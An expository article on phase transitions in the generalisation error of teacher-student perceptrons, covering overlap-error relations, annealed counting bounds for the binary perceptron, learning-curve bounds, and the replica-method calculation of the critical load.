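# Phase transitions in the generalisation error of teacher-student perceptrons

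## The teacher-student perceptron and its learning curve

The teacher-student perceptron is a mathematical model of learning from examples. One simple neural network, the teacher, labels a set of random inputs, and a second, the student, has to reproduce the labelling rule from those examples alone. The model leaves out nearly everything that makes real networks complicated, so physicists can calculate how often the student will be wrong on new inputs, given the amount of training data. As the amount of data grows, this error falls smoothly in some versions of the model and drops suddenly at a critical amount in others. Physicists call the sudden drop a phase transition, like the boiling of water at a critical temperature.

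A perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced around 1960, has a single layer of weights. It multiplies each of N input numbers by its own weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The weights form a vector w in N dimensions, and a flat boundary perpendicular to w separates the inputs that get +1 from those that get −1. Only the direction of w affects the boundary, so theorists fix the length of w at √N. The spherical perceptron has continuous weights, so w can be any point on the sphere of radius √N. In the binary perceptron, often called the Ising perceptron in older papers, every weight is +1 or −1, so w must be one of the 2^N corners of a hypercube inscribed in that sphere.

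Engel and Van den Broeck's *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* begins with an example small enough to simulate in full. A perceptron with 20 inputs receives two ten-digit binary numbers side by side and should output +1 when the left one is larger. It does this perfectly if the weights are 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1 for the left-hand digits, and the negatives of these values for the right-hand digits. Engel and Van den Broeck started from random weights, drew some of the roughly one million possible inputs as training examples, and adjusted the weights after each mistake until the network classified all the examples correctly. They then tested it on every possible input. With no training examples, it was wrong half the time. With a few hundred, the error was small, even though the network had trained on fewer than one in a thousand of the possible inputs.

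Comparing two numbers is a realisable rule, meaning that some student can reproduce it without error. The perfect weights define a second perceptron, the teacher. In the standard model, the teacher's weights and the inputs are drawn at random. The input components are independent and either equal ±1 or follow a bell curve. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) point out in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* that this choice makes no difference for large N, because only the mean and variance of the components enter the calculation. The student receives the inputs and the labels but not the teacher's weights. In the simplest setting, it has the same architecture as the teacher, so a binary student learns from a binary teacher and a spherical student from a spherical one.

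### From overlap to error

The training error is the fraction of the P training examples that the student gets wrong. The generalisation error, ε, is the probability that the student and teacher disagree on a new random input. A student can have zero training error and a large ε.

For perceptrons ε depends on a single number, the overlap r between the student's weights w and the teacher's weights w\*. It is their inner product divided by N:

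r = (w · w\*)/N.

Both vectors have length √N, so r is the cosine of the angle θ between them. In the binary case, r = 1 − 2d, where d is the fraction of the student's weights that have the wrong sign.

The formula for ε follows from a drawing in two dimensions. An input x affects the two outputs only through w · x and w\* · x, so the only part of x that counts is the part in the plane containing w and w\*. Random inputs favour no direction in that plane (with ±1 components this needs large N and the central limit theorem). Each network's boundary cuts the plane in a straight line perpendicular to its weight vector, and the two lines therefore cross at the same angle θ as the vectors. Teacher and student disagree exactly when x falls into one of the two opposite wedges between the lines. Together the wedges take up 2θ of the full 2π, which gives

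ε = θ/π = arccos(r)/π.

At r = 0 the vectors are perpendicular and ε = 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. At r = 1 they coincide and ε = 0. An overlap of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees and an ε of about 0.25, so a binary student with 15 per cent of its weights wrong misclassifies about 25 per cent of new inputs. Close to r = 1 the error shrinks only as the square root of 1 − r, so at r = 0.99, when a binary student has one weight in two hundred wrong, ε is still about 0.045.

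### Which student?

Many different students usually fit the same training data, so the model must include a rule for choosing among them. The version space is the set of all students that classify every training example correctly. On the sphere, the first example leaves a half-sphere, and later examples cut this down to a smaller convex region that always contains the teacher. For the binary perceptron, the version space consists of the hypercube corners inside that region. Lucibello and Malatesta note that a path from one such corner to another may have to pass through corners that do not fit the data. This makes the binary problem much harder for algorithms.

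The usual choice is the Gibbs student, which is drawn uniformly at random from the version space. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026) give a good Bayesian reason for this choice in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*. A weight vector that contradicts any label has likelihood zero and every other vector has likelihood one, so if all teachers were equally probable before the data, all members of the version space are equally probable afterwards. The ε of a Gibbs student is thus the error of a typical student that fits the data. A particular training algorithm may well find an atypical student, whose error the calculated curve need not describe.

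Training is often noisy and does not always reach a perfect fit. To allow for this, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, used a Gibbs distribution with temperature T. A student that makes E errors on the training set has a probability proportional to exp(−βE), where β = 1/T. One additional error makes a student about 2.7 times less probable at T = 1, and about 7.4 times less probable at T = 0.5. At T = 0, students that make any training errors have zero probability, so the Gibbs student is again a random member of the version space. At very high T, each example barely changes the probabilities, so it takes many more examples to have the same effect.

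### Why P and N grow together

How well a perceptron learns depends on the load α = P/N, the ratio of examples to weights. A hundred examples are plenty for ten weights but far too few for a million. Seung and colleagues found that P must generally grow in proportion to N if the improvement in ε is to stay finite in large networks. Counting bits makes this plausible. Specifying a binary teacher takes N bits, and each ±1 label provides at most one, so fewer than N examples cannot determine the teacher.

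Theorists therefore let P and N go to infinity together with α fixed, which they call the thermodynamic limit. Random differences between training sets average out in this limit, and one curve describes almost every data set. Only in this limit can the average error jump discontinuously, since at finite N it changes steeply but continuously. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (Martin and Mahoney, 2017) contrasts this limit with the one more familiar in machine learning theory, which fixes the class of possible networks and lets the amount of data grow without bound. For a perceptron, that means sending α to infinity, past any transition at finite α. The thermodynamic limit is still in use, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review of deep learning, has a section on its learning curves and phase transitions.

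The word "load" can mislead, because it comes from models of memory in which a high load does harm. In the Hopfield model, a network of N interconnected neurons stores patterns in its connections, and each additional pattern interferes with the rest. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, showed that such a network works as a memory only up to about 0.14 patterns per neuron. According to Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, a network loaded beyond that limit settles into states that have nothing in common with the stored patterns. In the teacher-student model, the examples do not interfere with one another, because they all come from the same rule and each one can only shrink the version space. A higher α therefore means more data per weight and better generalisation. Some authors avoid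 this confusion by using another name, such as Lucibello and Malatesta's "constraint density".

### Reading the curve in both directions

The learning curve plots ε against α. It starts at 0.5, when there are no data. For the spherical perceptron, it then falls smoothly over the whole range of α. The formulas of Benatti and colleagues give an overlap of about 2α/π when α is small and an error of about 0.625/α when α is large, so doubling a large amount of data roughly halves the error. The binary perceptron's curve starts similarly, but at α ≈ 1.245 its error jumps from roughly a quarter to exactly zero.

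Most accounts describe how generalisation suddenly improves as α, the number of examples per weight, increases, but the curve can equally be read as α decreases. With 1.3 examples per weight, the typical binary student that fits the data is the teacher itself. If examples are removed until 1.2 per weight are left, the typical fitting student is wrong on more than a quarter of new inputs. The training error stays at zero because the teacher always fits the data, so the change can't be detected from it. Martin and Mahoney emphasise this second reading, in which reducing α below its critical value ruins performance on test data while the fit to the training data stays good. They propose that corrupting the labels of a deep network has a similar effect.

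At a first-order transition, r jumps from one value to another as the load α changes. At a continuous transition, also called second-order, r has no jump but its slope changes abruptly. For instance, r might stay at zero up to some critical load and only then begin to climb. Since ε is a function of r, ε jumps or bends at the same load. The spherical perceptron's r changes smoothly with α, so it has no transition, however fast its error falls. Martin and Mahoney's informal definition of a phase transition, a discontinuity in the aggregate properties of the system, fits only the first-order kind.

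After a first-order transition, the previously dominant state can survive as a metastable state, which is only locally stable, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. The load at which the metastable state disappears is its spinodal. In Kinzel's sketch of a binary perceptron under noisy training, the equilibrium error drops to zero, while a second branch with poor generalisation continues to higher loads. A student that improves by small steps can get stuck on that branch, so a simulation may show the jump at a higher load than equilibrium theory predicts.

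### Storing random labels

Physicists first studied perceptrons without a teacher. In the storage problem, the inputs are random and each label is decided by a coin flip. There is no rule to infer, so r is zero, every student has ε = 0.5, and generalisation has no meaning. The remaining question is whether any student can fit all the labels. For the spherical perceptron, this is possible only below α = 2. Kinzel gives an example below that limit, with 250 randomly coloured points in 200 dimensions. The chance that no perceptron can separate the two colours is about 4 in 10^23, and Rosenblatt's training rule found one that does. A perfect training score alone is therefore not evidence that there was anything to learn.

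Binary weights can store less. N of them can hold at most N bits, so the limit is at most α = 1. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, predicted a limit of about 0.83 and gave a simple geometric argument for a value of roughly that size. The spherical students that fit the labels occupy a fraction of the sphere that shrinks as α grows. When that fraction reaches about 1/2^N, only one of the 2^N hypercube corners should fall inside the region. This happens near α = 0.85. The argument assumes that the region's shape is unrelated to the hypercube, which is only approximately true.

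Mathematicians took more than three decades to prove the prediction. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (Ding and Sun, 2018) showed that the threshold is at least the predicted value, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) showed that it is at most that value, but each proof assumed a numerical condition on an explicit function. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) completed the proof by verifying both conditions with computer-assisted interval arithmetic. The threshold is 0.8330786 to seven decimal places.

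This storage threshold marks where a binary perceptron can no longer fit random labels, while the jump at 1.245 is a change in how well a typical student that fits the teacher's labels generalises. At α = 1, a binary perceptron cannot fit random labels but can fit a teacher's labels without error, and the typical student that does so is still far from the teacher.

Research moved from one problem to the other at the end of the 1980s. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989), an early example, studied a perceptron that learns from a fixed reference perceptron, whereas previous work had used randomly defined rules. Gardner and Derrida (*Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks*, 1989), Györgyi (1990), and Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (*Learning from examples in large neural networks*, 1990) all used statistical physics to find that a perceptron with ±1 weights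 passes abruptly to perfect generalisation. Sompolinsky and colleagues also found that when the weights are continuous and the training error varies smoothly with them, ε eventually falls only in inverse proportion to the number of examples. These methods were not rigorous, but Baum and Lyuu soon proved in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that perfect generalisation does set in at a finite load. With at least 2.0821 examples per weight, the probability that any binary perceptron other than the teacher fits all the examples vanishes as N grows.

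## Estimating the transition by counting the students that fit the data

A few lines of algebra are often enough to tell whether a teacher-student model has a sudden transition, and roughly at what load. The method is to group the students by their generalisation error ε, count each group, and work out how many in each still fit the data after P examples.

A student with error ε agrees with the teacher on a random input with probability 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it agrees on all P of them with probability (1 − ε)^P. If Ω(ε) students have error ε before training, then on average

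Ω(ε) (1 − ε)^P

of them remain in the version space. Introductions to the field such as *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) use the same product. Its two factors pull in opposite directions. Nearly all students have an ε close to 0.5, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, but these students also disappear fastest. After 100 examples, a student with ε = 0.5 survives with a probability of about 1 in 10^30, and a student with ε = 0.1 with a probability of about 3 in 100,000.

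Both factors are exponential in N. Writing Ω(ε) as exp(N s(ε)) defines the entropy s(ε), the logarithm of the number of students per weight. With P = αN, the average number of survivors becomes

exp(N [s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)]).

The term −α ln(1 − ε) is the penalty for error ε. Physicists call it an energy, and for small ε it is close to αε. When N is large, almost all the survivors have an error close to the ε that maximises the bracket, because at N = 10,000 a difference of 0.01 in the bracket changes the average number of survivors by a factor of e^100. This ε is the estimated error of a Gibbs student. If the set of possible students is discrete, a positive bracket means that there are exponentially many survivors on average, and a negative one means that there are almost certainly none.

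### Continuous weights

For the spherical perceptron, Ω is a volume. The students at angle θ from the teacher occupy a volume proportional to (sin θ)^(N − 2), so s(ε) = ln sin(πε), up to a constant. The entropy is highest at ε = 0.5 and falls to minus infinity as ε goes to zero, because a single point on the sphere has no volume.

Close to the teacher, the entropy is ln ε plus a constant. Setting the slope of ln ε − αε to zero gives ε = 1/α, as Martin and Mahoney show. The maximum never reaches ε = 0 at any finite α, because the entropy's slope, 1/ε, exceeds α close enough to the teacher. It also can't jump as α grows, because ln sin(πε) and ln(1 − ε) are both concave, so their sum has only one maximum. Without the small-ε approximation, the estimate is ε ≈ 0.35 at α = 1 and 0.089 at α = 10. The exact theory gives an error of 0.625/α at large α, so the count predicts the 1/α decay correctly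 but overestimates the error by 60 per cent.

### Binary weights

For the binary perceptron, Ω is an ordinary number. There are "N choose j" students with j wrong weights, and if p = j/N is the fraction of wrong weights, this is about exp(N H(p)), where

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

is the binary entropy. Natural logarithms give it in units called nats, in which its maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Since p = (1 − r)/2 and r = cos(πε), the entropy is

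s(ε) = H(sin²(πε/2)).

At ε = 0 there is exactly one student, the teacher, so s(0) = 0. For small ε the entropy is approximately −(π²/2) ε² ln ε, which has zero slope at ε = 0, while the penalty for fitting the data rises in proportion to ε. At every positive load, the penalty therefore exceeds the entropy for small enough positive ε. This leaves a gap with no fitting students between the teacher's small peak at ε = 0 and the main body of students. The gap produces the jump in generalisation error because the main body cannot reach ε = 0 gradually.

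The gap exists because the students closest to the teacher are few and misclassify many inputs. With 100 weights, only 100 students differ from the teacher in a single weight, and each misclassifies 6.4 per cent of inputs.

The numbers are easier to work out in terms of the overlap. The exponent per weight is

H2(r) + α ln(1 − arccos(r)/π),

where H2(r) is the binary entropy of (1 + r)/2. At r = 1 it is zero whatever the load, because the teacher always fits. It also has a maximum at a lower r, which moves as follows.

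| Load α | r at the maximum | ε at the maximum | Height of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.390 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.157 |
| 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.081 |
| 1.448 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.22 | −0.041 |
| 1.73 | 0.89 | 0.15 | −0.070 |

With 100 weights and 100 examples, a height of 0.157 means that between six and seven million wrong students fit the data on average. With 160 examples, the average is about 0.02. The height reaches zero at α ≈ 1.448, and from there on the teacher dominates the count, so the estimated error drops from 0.25 to 0. As a check, at r = 0.7 the entropy is 0.4227 and ln(1 − ε) is −0.2919, which gives a critical load of 0.4227/0.2919 ≈ 1.448.

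The maximum persists below zero until α ≈ 1.73, the spinodal of the estimate, where it merges with the minimum that separates it from the teacher. On the branch between 1.448 and 1.73 its height is negative, so at zero temperature hardly any training set leaves a student there. The branch becomes important once students may make training errors.

The small-ε formula for the entropy helps explain the mechanism but does not locate the transition accurately. Its slope never exceeds about 2.2, so using it at all values of ε would put the spinodal at 2.2 instead of 1.73.

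### From an estimate to a proof

The average count also gives a rigorous bound, because the probability that at least one wrong student fits the data cannot exceed the average number of wrong students that fit. If this average goes to zero, the teacher is almost certainly the only student that fits the data. Gardner and Derrida used this bound in 1989 to show that the binary perceptron must generalise perfectly above a load of about 1.448.

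Proving this rigorously takes some care, especially for ±1 inputs, because the formula ε = arccos(r)/π is then exact only for large N. Baum and Lyuu's *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* gives a proof that covers such inputs. It shows that at a load of 2.0821, the probability that any wrong student fits all the data is only about 2^(−√N). Their numerical results suggested that the true threshold was no higher than 1.5.

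Lyuu and Rivin (1992), in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, closed the gap between 2.0821 and Gardner and Derrida's value. For ±1 inputs, they showed that the average number of wrong students that fit the data grows exponentially with N below α = 1.44797 and shrinks to zero above it, as 2 to a negative power proportional to √N. They also did numerical calculations for up to 1,000,002 weights.

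The √N comes from the students nearest the teacher, which differ from it in one weight. Such a student has an error of about 2/(π√N), so it fits all αN examples with a probability of about exp(−0.64 α√N). There are only N of these students, so the average number that fit goes to zero as N grows, but more slowly than the average number for the main body of students, which falls exponentially in N. Above the threshold, any wrong student that still fits is most likely to be a near-copy of the teacher.

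### A bound on the whole curve

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues extend the argument from a single critical load to the entire learning curve in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. They divide the students into error shells, each containing all the students with the same ε. For any chosen error level, they add up the average numbers of survivors in all the shells above it. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so this total is an upper bound on the probability that at least one student above that level fits the data.

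In the thermodynamic limit, the sum reduces to a comparison of the entropy s(ε), or any continuous upper bound on it, with −α ln(1 − ε). The largest error at which the two curves cross is ε\*. Beyond ε\*, the expected number of students that fit the data is exponentially small in every shell. The total over these shells also goes to zero as long as the number of shells does not grow exponentially, and the binary perceptron has only N + 1. With probability approaching 1, no fitting student then has an error noticeably above ε\*.

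The rightmost crossing bounds the error of every student that fits the data, whichever algorithm found it, whereas the maximum of the exponent estimates the error of a random such student (a Gibbs student). The bound is therefore looser than the estimate. For the binary perceptron at α = 1, the bound is exactly ε = 0.5, no better than guessing, while the estimate is 0.33. At α = 1.2 they are 0.43 and 0.30. They meet at 0.25 when α reaches 1.448, and beyond that load the only crossing left is at zero.

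The curves also cross at a smaller error, nearer the teacher. Haussler and colleagues show that, with high probability, only the teacher fits the data with an error below this crossing. At α = 1.2 the crossing is at about 0.12, so every other student that fits the data has an error between 0.12 and 0.43. These students lie in a ring around the teacher that disappears at α = 1.448. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) describes the teacher in a related binary model as an isolated solution for the same reason.

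The union bound requires a finite number of students. The sum diverges when the weights are continuous, so the calculation for the spherical perceptron remains an estimate. Haussler and colleagues suggest replacing an infinite class with a finite set of representatives, chosen so that every student is close to one of them. A finer set contains a better approximation to the teacher but also more candidates to eliminate. They leave open whether this is the best approach.

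### Reading a transition off the entropy

Once s(ε) is known, the bound can be found graphically. The term −α ln(1 − ε) is nearly a straight line through the origin that becomes steeper as α grows, and the bound is the rightmost point where it crosses s(ε). This crossing moves left as α grows. If the entropy is constant, the crossing moves smoothly and the bound falls roughly as 1/α. If the entropy has a single peak and starts with zero slope, as in the binary perceptron, the crossing first climbs slowly up the right side of the peak, then passes over the top, speeds up, and disappears when the line no longer touches the curve.

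An entropy curve with one peak does not always lead to perfect generalisation. If the curve is high enough near ε = 0, then once the line no longer touches the peak, it still meets the curve at a small error. The bound jumps to that error and then declines gradually. If the curve has two separate peaks, the bound can jump twice, for instance from a high error to a moderate one and then to zero.

An extra peak may not add a jump to the bound. Haussler and colleagues describe a case with a small peak between two larger ones. By the time there are enough examples to eliminate the students under the right peak, the line has already risen above the middle one. The bound therefore jumps past the middle peak, an effect they call shadowing. Even if exponentially many students have that intermediate error, they are eliminated before they can become the worst remaining ones. Predicting a series of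 plateaus from a histogram of errors therefore requires checking for shadowing.

For a realisable rule, the way the error vanishes depends on how s(ε) behaves near zero. If s(ε) grows as ε^y for small ε, there are three cases. If y is greater than 1, the bound drops to zero at a first-order transition. If y equals 1, the transition is continuous, and the bound falls to zero linearly as α approaches its critical value. If y lies between 0 and 1, the bound falls as a power of α without any transition. The binary perceptron has y = 2, apart from a logarithm. These three cases are a special case of a classification by Haussler and colleagues, who built on an earlier one by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby.

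### When a jump in the bound is a jump in the error

Haussler and colleagues warn that a sudden drop in their bound does not necessarily mean a sudden drop in the true error. The bound can stay high while the true error falls gradually, then drop suddenly once the argument behind it becomes strong enough. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, also notes doubts in the literature about whether the transitions in such bounds occur in actual learning curves.

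*Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds* (Langford and McAllester, 2004) gives a clear example of a jump in the bound without a jump in the true error. Bounds of this type depend on how confident one wants to be that they hold. A tiny increase in the required confidence can bring a large group of high-error students back into consideration, which makes the bound jump upwards. The true error of a trained student stays the same because it does not depend on the chosen confidence level.

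In other cases the jump is real. Suppose each student is a function of N yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 only if every input in some chosen subset is 1, and the teacher always outputs 1. A student whose subset contains i inputs agrees with the teacher on a random example with probability 1/2^i. There are at most N^i such students, so on average no more than (N/2^P)^i of them fit all P examples. This number falls sharply when P passes log₂ N, which is 10 examples for N = 1,024. Haussler and colleagues confirmed the jump by an exact calculation. Each example rules out about half of the inputs that the remaining students could still contain, so after log₂ N examples almost none are left. The amount of data should be measured here by P/log N, because the transition would be invisible at any fixed value of P/N. If the teacher always outputs 0 instead, the bound for the same class of students declines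 gradually. A claim about a transition may therefore need to specify the teacher, although for the binary perceptron every teacher gives the same curve.

Haussler and colleagues also proved that the entropy alone cannot give a substantially better bound. For almost any s(ε), they construct a class of functions with that entropy in which a student with an error close to the bound survives with at least a constant probability. The functions in these classes agree with the teacher on most inputs and differ from it in an intricate pattern on the rest, so most examples eliminate no students. Real jumps of every kind described above therefore occur in some models, but showing that they occur in a given model requires more information than its entropy.

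For the binary perceptron, the gap around the teacher implies that the error of a typical fitting student jumps to zero somewhere between α = 1 and α = 1.448, but does not determine where. Below α = 1 there are fewer label bits than weights, so many students must fit the data, and a random one is almost never the teacher. Above α = 1.448 only the teacher fits. Between these loads, the left crossing rises from about 0.08 to 0.25, so any fitting student other than the teacher has an error of at least 0.08. The typical error therefore cannot fall to zero continuously.

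### Comparison with worst-case bounds

The standard theory of generalisation in machine learning, due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, does not predict this jump. Its bounds hold for every distribution of inputs and every teacher. They depend on the class of students only through its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For a realisable rule, the bound falls as the VC dimension divided by P, up to logarithms, and for the binary perceptron this is of order N/P.

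Such a bound guarantees perfect learning only when it falls below the smallest error a wrong student can have. For the binary perceptron this error is about 2/(π√N), so the number of examples must be of order N^(3/2). A simpler bound that uses only the number of students, 2^N, limits the error to about N ln 2/P, which falls below the smallest error at P ≈ 1.09 N^(3/2). With 10,000 weights that is about 1.09 million examples, whereas the shell bound requires 14,480.

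To rule out all students above a certain error, the simpler bound treats each of the 2^N students as if its error were exactly at that level. The shell bound instead gives each group of students with the same error its own survival probability. Students with one wrong weight are as hard to eliminate as the simpler bound assumes, but there are only N of them. A few examples per weight eliminate almost all the others, which have errors near 0.5.

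The Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound is still correct. Haussler and colleagues note that for any class of students there is some input distribution under which it is essentially the best possible. It is loose here because the perceptron's inputs are spread evenly over all directions. Its smoothness is not evidence against a transition because, as Martin and Mahoney point out, a quantity with a smooth upper bound need not be smooth itself.

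Calculating s(ε) for the sharper bound requires knowing the input distribution and, in general, the teacher. Haussler and colleagues regard their theory as a way of understanding learning curves, not as a practical tool. Langford and McAllester removed part of this obstacle by proving that replacing the unknown distribution of true errors with the histogram of the students' training errors still gives a valid bound. This bound is looser, because chance variation in the training errors broadens the histogram, but it is usually still much tighter than a bound based only on the number of students.

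### If no student is perfect

The binary perceptron's jump depends on having exactly one best student. Haussler and colleagues tested this with a teacher whose weights are all +1 and students that must have at least a certain fraction of −1 weights. The lowest attainable error is then above zero, and many students share it. At that error the entropy is positive and the cost is zero, so the two curves always cross at a slightly higher error, where the bound can settle as it falls. The jump disappears from the bound once the lowest attainable error exceeds 0.01224, which corresponds to fewer than four required −1 weights in 10,000. With noise in the inputs instead, a jump to a non-zero error persists as long as the lowest attainable error is below 0.01969.

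These figures suggest that a sudden transition is fragile, but they apply to the bound and depend on how tightly one can estimate the cost. Counting is also less reliable here. In 1992, Seung and colleagues compared it with the exact theory of the perceptron and found that it generally predicts the wrong shape of learning curve for rules that no student can reproduce, though it is a very good approximation for realisable rules.

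### Average and typical training sets

Even for the realisable binary perceptron, the estimate of 1.448 is 16 per cent higher than the exact critical load of about 1.245. Lyuu and Rivin's theorem is consistent with this, because below 1.44797 it concerns only the average number of wrong students that fit, and that average can be large even if nearly every training set has none. For example, if one training set in a million had a billion wrong students that fit and all the others had none, the average would be a thousand.

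Something like this happens between 1.245 and 1.448. With 1,000 weights and 1,300 examples, the formula gives an average of about 10^20 wrong students, yet for almost every training set the teacher is the only student that fits. The large average comes from rare training sets that enormous numbers of wrong students fit. Haussler and colleagues explain this by noting that similar students tend to fit the same training sets. Examples that don't reveal one student's mistakes often don't reveal those of similar students either. The union bound ignores these correlations and adds up the students' individual probabilities of fitting the data.

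Physicists call the logarithm of the average number of fitting students the annealed average, and the average of the logarithm the quenched average. Taking the logarithm before averaging reduces the influence of rare training sets that many students fit. In the example above, the logarithm for a training set with a billion wrong students is only about 21, and such sets are so rare that the quenched average is practically zero. Lucibello and Malatesta point out that, by Jensen's inequality, the annealed average is never smaller than the quenched one. For a model with discrete weights, the annealed estimate of the load at which only the teacher remains is therefore an upper limit on the true value.

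In *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (1991), Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby used the annealed average to predict sudden learning in two perceptrons with discrete weights, and checked the predictions with Monte Carlo simulations, which draw students at random from the Gibbs distribution. The predictions were quantitatively accurate at high temperature, where the two averages coincide (Biehl, *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, 2021), but only qualitatively correct at low temperature.

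Researchers still use the annealed count because it is much easier than the exact calculation. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) uses the sign of an annealed entropy to determine whether a diffusion model, a network that generates images and other data by removing noise, is in a phase where it memorises its training data or generalises. For the binary perceptron, the annealed count correctly predicts a first-order transition to zero error and an error of about a quarter just before the transition, but finding the critical load requires the quenched average.

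## Computing the transition exactly with the replica method

The annealed count puts the binary perceptron's transition too high because a few unusual training sets contribute most of the average. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there are 2^30 students, about a billion, and each training example eliminates either 10 or 90 per cent of those remaining, with equal probability. Each example leaves half of them on average, so the average number left after 20 examples is 2^10, or 1,024. But a typical training set has about ten examples of each kind, which leave 2^30 × 0.9^10 × 0.1^10 ≈ 0.04 students, or effectively none. About two-thirds of the average comes from training sets in which at least 18 of the 20 examples eliminate only 10 per cent, and only about one training set in 5,000 is like this.

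The quenched average avoids this problem because it averages the logarithm, which turns the product of 20 factors into a sum of 20 terms, and a sum of many independent terms is usually close to its average. The average of ln 0.9 and ln 0.1 is ln 0.3, so an example typically leaves 30 per cent of the students rather than 50.

For the perceptron, let Z be the number of students in the version space. The quantity to calculate is

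φ = ⟨ln Z⟩/N,

where the angle brackets denote the average over teachers and training sets, and N goes to infinity. A typical training set then leaves about exp(Nφ) students. Lucibello and Malatesta call φ the entropy of solutions. Many papers use the more general term "free entropy", which means the same thing as long as students make no training errors.

Averaging ln Z directly is difficult, because Z is a sum over 2^N students and the logarithm of a sum does not split into simpler parts. Physicists met the same difficulty in spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions, and got round it with the replica method. Elizabeth Gardner later applied the method to perceptrons. It replaces the logarithm with powers of Z:

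⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (n → 0) of (1/n) ln⟨Z^n⟩.

This works because Z^n = exp(n ln Z), which is close to 1 + n ln Z when n is tiny. In the made-up example, the same formula gives the fraction of students that an example effectively leaves. As n decreases, the rare training sets have less influence, and the fraction falls from 0.64 for n = 2 to 0.5 for n = 1 (the annealed average), 0.4 for n = 1/2 and 0.32 for n = 0.1. As n goes to zero, their influence disappears and the fraction tends to the typical value of 0.3.

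### Counting groups of students

For a whole number n, Z^n is the number of ways to pick n students, with repeats allowed, that all fit the same training set. These n students, called replicas, share their training data but do not influence one another.

The examples are independent, so the probability that n given students all fit P examples is the P-th power of the probability that they all agree with the teacher on one random input x. The input affects their outputs only through the teacher's sum w\* · x/√N and the students' sums w^a · x/√N, where a runs from 1 to n. When N is large, these n + 1 sums follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, so only their correlations matter:

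r_a = (w^a · w\*)/N and q_ab = (w^a · w^b)/N.

The r_a are the familiar overlaps with the teacher. The new quantities q_ab measure the similarity between two students that fit the same data.

The calculation now has the same form as the annealed one, but with groups of n students in place of single students. It multiplies the number of groups with given overlaps by the probability that such a group survives all P examples. Both are exponential in N, so the overlaps with the largest product dominate. With n = 1 there is no q_ab, and the result is the annealed estimate. For n ≥ 2, the calculation includes the correlations between students that the annealed estimate ignores.

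### Replica symmetry and the limit n → 0

Finding the best values for all the overlaps at once is too hard in general, so the next step is to assume replica symmetry, which means that every r_a has the same value r and every q_ab the same value q. This is the simplest possibility, since nothing distinguishes one replica from another. Under this assumption, any two random students in the version space are almost always the same distance apart.

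Under this assumption, each student's sum splits into two parts, √q z + √(1 − q) z_a, where the Gaussian variable z is shared by all the students and z_a is specific to student a. Given z, the students' outputs are independent, so the probability that all n output +1 is the n-th power of the probability that one does. Since n is now an exponent, it need not be a whole number, and letting it go to zero produces a logarithm.

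Two abbreviations keep the result short. H(y) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds y, and ∫Dz means the average over a standard Gaussian variable z. In the form that Lucibello and Malatesta give, the result is

φ = extr [ −q̂(1 − q)/2 − r r̂ + ∫Dz ln 2cosh(√q̂ z + r̂) + 2α ∫Dz H(rz/√(q − r²)) ln H(√(q/(1 − q)) z) ].

The auxiliary parameters q̂ and r̂ come from counting the students with given overlaps. "Extr" means evaluating the bracket at a saddle point, where its derivatives with respect to q, r, q̂ and r̂ all vanish. The terms without α give the logarithm, per weight, of the number of students, and the term with α gives the logarithm of the fraction of students that the data do not rule out. The calculation replaces a sum over 2^N students with two one-dimensional integrals.

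Apart from assuming replica symmetry, the derivation has two weak points. It takes a formula derived for whole numbers n and applies it near n = 0, and it lets N go to infinity before n goes to zero, although the definition of φ requires the opposite order. The resulting formula was therefore only a prediction until mathematicians proved it without replicas.

### Why the teacher looks like a random student

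The solutions of these equations always have q = r and q̂ = r̂. Two random fitting students are therefore as similar to each other as either is to the teacher.

Given the training data, the teacher is a uniformly random member of the version space, just like a Gibbs student. Any average that involves the teacher and a student therefore equals the same average for two students drawn independently. Physicists call this the Nishimori condition.

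The condition requires the student to use the right architecture, distribution of possible teachers and noise level, so that only the teacher's weights are unknown. Catania, Decelle and Seoane (2023) point out in *The Copycat Perceptron* that the labels here contain no noise, so the matching temperature is T = 0. The condition fails in the storage problem because there is no teacher. In that case r = 0, but q is positive at any positive load.

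With q = r and q̂ = r̂, the entropy becomes

φ = −r̂(1 + r)/2 + ∫Dz ln 2cosh(√r̂ z + r̂) + 2α ∫Dz H(kz) ln H(kz), with k = √(r/(1 − r)),

and the saddle-point equations are

r = ∫Dz tanh(√r̂ z + r̂),

r̂ = α/(π√(1 − r²)) ∫Dz 1/H(√(r/(1 + r)) z).

These equations can be solved more simply than by the usual iteration. Choosing a value of r̂ gives r through the equation with the tanh, and substituting both into the other equation gives α. Repeating this for increasing r̂ traces out every solution with r below 1, stable or not. As r̂ grows from zero, α rises to a maximum of about 1.492, where r is about 0.89, and then falls.

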